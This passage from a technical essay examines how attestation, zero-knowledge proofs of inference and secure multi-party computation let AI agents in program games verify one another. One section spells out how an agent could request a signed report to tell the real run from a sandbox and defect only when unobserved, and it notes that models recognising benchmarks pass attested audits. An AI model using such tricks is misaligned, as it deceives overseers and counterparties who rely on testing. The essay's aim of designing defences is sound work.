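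AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), attests an agent's behaviour instead of its identity. It checks whether the agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised task. This could expose an agent that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, which a matching hash would not. But in a game with a single move, the evidence comes too late unless the players have left deposits or a common executor can hold back their actions.

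### Attested audits

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same hardware to safety testing. The auditor and the developer load the benchmark, the audit code and the model into protected memory, run the tests there and publish the attested result in a public registry. Users can then check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. The developer's weights and the auditor's questions can stay private. A prototype ran typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

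FairBot needs to run a copy of its counterpart, but few companies would hand over the weights of a valuable model. With attested hardware, player 1 could instead send the weights in encrypted form to a machine where player 2's approved program runs the model and reports only its action.

Hardware attestation wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test. A model that complies whenever it detects a benchmark will also pass an attested audit, and the signature will certify a misleading result.

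### A signature that gives away the real run

Attestation can make sandbox detection easier. Suppose player 2 simulates player 1's agent in a sandbox. The agent sends its counterpart a random number and asks for a signed report on FairBot that contains the number. In the real run, player 2's machine replies with a valid report. In the sandbox, the imitation of player 2 can't do this because it has no signing key and an old report would contain the wrong number.

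The agent can therefore cooperate when it gets no valid report and defect when it gets one. No number of simulated runs will expose the agent, because it relies on a clue found only in the real run. If player 2's machine answers nine out of ten real requests, player 1 averages 3.9 against FairBot and player 2 averages 0.3.

Most clues that an agent is in a sandbox get weaker as the operator improves the sandbox, but attestation doesn't, because it is designed to be impossible to fake. Requesting it also looks innocent, since an honest agent has good reason to ask what its counterpart is running before it cooperates.

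Player 2 could edit the simulated copy so that its signature check always succeeds. That may work if the check is one separate function, but player 2 has to find every place where the agent uses the result. Two other remedies don't require this.

Player 2 can insist that the check happen outside the agent's view. A short program, the gatekeeper, requests player 2's report, verifies it and starts the agent only if the report is valid. Otherwise the gatekeeper defects without starting the agent. The agent never sees the nonce, the report or the verdict, so it receives the same inputs in both runs. A proof of noninterference should treat all three as part of the surroundings that must not affect the agent's action. However, the agent can't judge a doubtful report for itself, such as one that lists outdated firmware.

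Alternatively, the players can run the simulations on attested hardware too. If the same approved program on the same chip handles simulated and real runs, both can produce genuine reports. The reports must not contain anything that distinguishes the runs, such as a counter, a label or a different chip number. Reports as detailed as Omega's would need care because they cover the input and the result.

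An agent could use the same trick on its own machine by asking the processor for an attestation report, which a copy running on ordinary hardware wouldn't get. The same two remedies apply.

### The physical attacks of 2025

All of this assumes that the signing keys stay secret. In 2025, researchers published three attacks in which someone with physical access places a small device between a server's processor and its memory. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked against an Intel technology on servers with the older DDR4 memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company van Schaik developed the third, TEE.fail, which extended the WireTap work to newer servers with DDR5.

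TEE.fail matters most here because it can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek reports that it affects protected environments from Intel and AMD, and that an attacker can also use the stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protections. Someone with such a key can sign a report for FairBot while running DefectBot, and the check will accept it.

The manufacturers consider attacks of this kind outside what their products are meant to prevent. Intel didn't change that position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations. After Battering RAM, Intel advised customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to a memory encryption feature in some of its Xeon processors that can help. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that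 no software or firmware update can fix that flaw.

This position is fairly reasonable for a company renting a server from a large cloud provider, since an attacker would have to get into the data centre. It is much less reassuring in a program game, where player 1 may keep the machine in its own office. The party that the attestation report is supposed to constrain then has physical access to the machine.

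How much doubt player 2 can tolerate depends on the stakes. Let s be the probability that player 1's report is forged to hide a defection. In the standard game, player 2 does better by cooperating if s is below 2/3, as with the owner's override button. In the trust game with the Bobble assistant, Alice gains $25,000 from an honest assistant and loses $100,000 to a dishonest one, so she should refuse if s is above 1/5. She would do better to require that the machine be kept in a data centre Bobble doesn't control.

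Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes research on an attack that needs no device. A malicious host infers data from a protected machine by watching shared resources, including how its cache behaves and how long operations take. Intel says software inside the protected environment can prevent this by following the company's guidance. Such a leak could matter in a game even if it exposes no keys, because a player who learns the other's sealed program early can adapt to it.

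### Proving that a committed model gave an answer

Cryptographic proof of execution needs no trusted chip. A provider publishes a commitment to a model, a fingerprint of the model's weights that the provider can't later match to different weights. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

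The prover turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations, and the verifier checks them at random points instead of repeating the calculation. This works because false equations rarely hold at a random point. For example, two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three values. If the verifier picks one of 2¹²⁴ possible values at random, a prover who substituted a different polynomial has almost no chance of passing the check.

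The largest recent demonstration is FlashProve, which *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced in November. It proves that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters per token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A one-time commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

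*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves more about a smaller model. The table also includes FlashProve-Next (Song, 2026) and zkLLM, an older system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) used as a baseline.

| System | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion | about 9 s per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 s |
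| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 s | 8 MiB | 0.01 s |

These systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. It doesn't cover random sampling, and a reply the provider has cut short passes as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where it stops. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve-Next is meant to cover ordinary commercial services, with random sampling and hidden prompts, but its full proofs so far are only for much smaller models.

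Generating a proof still takes much more computation than running the model normally. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long. This overhead hardly matters for one important decision, because a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

The proofs also depend on software that someone has to check. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's developers don't promise that its paper, its protocol in Lean and the code that runs all match. A slow second verifier, written in Lean, gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof.

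### What such a proof adds to a program game

FlashProve would work well for a prompt that contains only fixed instructions and player 2's program, because the model can answer with one token, "cooperate" or "defect". FlashProve checks the most likely token, so there is no random seed and the same prompt always gives the same answer. Player 2 could then learn the model's move without having the weights.

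Sable solves two problems that the proof about the wrapper left open. Solberg replaces the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic to rule out rounding differences between processors. This makes the model somewhat less accurate. On one standard set of texts, the exact version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Sable also derives the random seed partly from a nonce that the client chooses, so the provider can't pick a seed that suits it.

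The provider can still refuse to answer until a favorable seed comes up. If player 1's model defects on 1% of seeds, player 1 would need about 100 attempts on average to get a defection. Solberg suggests counting refusals. In a one-shot game, player 2 can treat the first refusal as a defection.

Sable's proof covers the prompt, so player 2 can read the prompt and check whether it contained a clock time or a message from the owner. Solberg warns that the client must receive the complete input, because if the beginning is hidden, the proof is about a different input from the one the client sees. If the prompt is complete and contains no such clues, the proof shows that the model had none to act on in that run, but like attestation, it doesn't bind the owner.

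### Cheaper checks

Much of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers, and a client can check such a product quickly. Suppose the weights are (2, 1) in the first row and (0, 3) in the second, and the input is (4, 5). The correct answer is (13, 15). Beforehand, the client secretly picks two random numbers, say 7 and 2, and uses them to combine the rows into 7 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (14, 13). To check the server's answer, the client compares 7 × 13 + 2 × 15 with 14 × 4 + 13 × 5. Both are 121. If the server had answered (13, 16), the first sum would have been 123.

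*Maverick* (2026) uses stored random combinations of this kind to check a server's calculations. For Llama 4, whose weights take about 400 GB, the client stores 3.3 GB and the server does no extra work. By comparison, *Maverick* cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. The client has to keep its random numbers secret, because a server that knew them could construct a wrong answer that passes the check. For the same reason, the client can't use the check to prove to a judge whether an answer is correct.

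*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes another shortcut, in which the provider commits to every intermediate value but reveals only those along selected paths through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. Checking only selected values can miss a change elsewhere, so the method works best with a deposit. If the check detects a false answer one time in four, a deposit of 4 is enough in the standard game.

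### Simulating jointly without an operator

Recursive joint simulation needs a device to run it, which Kovarik and colleagues picture as a physical machine with a screen. Attested hardware could serve as that machine. Secure multi-party computation would remove the need for a machine by letting the players compute together on data that neither of them can read.

For example, player 1 has the number 7, player 2 has 5, and they want to find the total without revealing either number. They keep only the last two digits of every result.

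1. Player 1 splits 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107. It keeps 62 and sends 45.
2. Player 2 splits 5 into 31 and 74, which add up to 105. It keeps 31 and sends 74.
3. Player 1 adds 62 and 74 and gets 36. Player 2 adds 45 and 31 and gets 76.
4. They reveal these results, which add up to 112, so the total is 12.

Each player chose its first piece at random, so the piece it sent revealed nothing. When only two numbers are added, the total reveals the other player's number, but the result of a larger calculation usually doesn't. Players can also multiply split numbers, though this takes extra messages. Any program with a fixed maximum running time can be built from additions and multiplications.

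For a joint simulation, the players would split their programs in this way and run every level on the pieces. Each would contribute a random number to decide whether to add another level, so neither could control the depth. At the end they would reveal only the real pair of actions. A program running like this has no clock or network and receives only the record of the levels below it, so it has no clues about whether it is being simulated. A simulation probability of 1/2 would therefore be enough for the standard game, which requires more than 1/3, and the players would run one simulation on average instead of 99.

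This is realistic for small programs like the donation rules that Alice and Bob gave Cecile. It is much harder for a large language model, because a model with 32 billion parameters needs roughly 32 billion multiplications per token, and the players have to do them on split numbers.

The method doesn't bind anyone either. In a two-player computation, one player can generally learn the result first and then quit. The players would still need deposits, or an executor to carry out the actions.

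### A donation from start to finish

Alice and Bob can combine several of these methods in their donation to charity. As before, each gains $20,000 if both give $100,000, and Alice gains $60,000 if only Bob gives. This time language models decide whether to give, and an attested program replaces Cecile.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the source code of an executor, and each works out its hash.
2. A data centre with no stake in the outcome starts the executor in protected memory. Alice and Bob each send a nonce and check the reports from the processor and the GPU, using software that their models can't see.
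3. The executor creates a signing key in protected memory. Alice and Bob each pay $100,000 into an account that follows only orders signed with that key and refunds them if no order arrives within a week.
4. Each sends the executor an encrypted model, a wrapper and a random number. The executor opens everything together, downloads the charity's latest accounts once and disconnects from the network.
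5. The executor checks a proof that each wrapper gives its model only fixed instructions, the other wrapper's text, the accounts and a seed, and that it can return only "give" or "keep". If a proof fails, it refunds both players.
6. The executor runs both models six times, with seeds based on both players' random numbers. Only after the last run does it choose, at random, which of the six will count.
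7. If either model answered "keep" in any of the other five runs, the executor refunds both players. Otherwise it carries out the answers from the chosen run.

Suppose Bob's model always gives and Alice submits one that gives with probability c. It passes the five test runs with probability c⁵. In the run that counts, Alice gains $20,000 if her model gives and $60,000 if it keeps, so her average gain is

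c⁵ × (60,000 − 40,000c).

This rises with c all the way to c = 1, so Alice does best with a model that always gives. With only one test run, her average gain would be c × (60,000 − 40,000c), which peaks at $22,500 when c = 3/4, more than the $20,000 she gets by always giving. With two or more test runs, she can't improve on always giving.

Choosing the real run afterwards protects Bob against clues that the proof about the wrapper does not cover. No run is the real one while it is happening, so a model has nothing to detect. Suppose Alice's model can measure time and works out which of the six runs it is in. If it keeps the money in only one of them, that run has a 1 in 6 chance of counting, which would earn Alice $60,000. Otherwise the deal collapses and she gets nothing. She averages $10,000, half of what she would get if the model gave every time.

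This trick works only because the executor can hold the money until all six runs are over. An agent that bargains with a live seller acts during the run, so its operator can't choose afterwards.

Extra runs also cause some deals between honest players to fail. If each model gets 1% of its answers wrong, all ten test answers are correct only about 90% of the time, so about one in ten of these deals fails.

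| Part | Failure it covers | What Alice and Bob still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attested executor | A player runs a different program or overrides its answer | The chip manufacturers, their signing keys and the data centre's staff |
| Verified wrapper | A model receives a clue or a late instruction, or sends the other player's program out | The proof checker and its list of possible inputs |
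| Sealed inputs | A player adapts its program to the other's, or the facts change between runs | The encryption, the source of the accounts and the executor's protection against leaks |
| Six runs, with the choice made afterwards | A model keeps the money now and then, or recognises a clue that the proof missed | That at least one player's random number is really random |

None of these parts covers what Alice does elsewhere. She may have been planning to give the same charity $100,000 next month anyway. If she quietly cancels that gift, the charity gains only Bob's money and Alice ends up $60,000 better off, even though every report, proof and signature in the transaction is valid.
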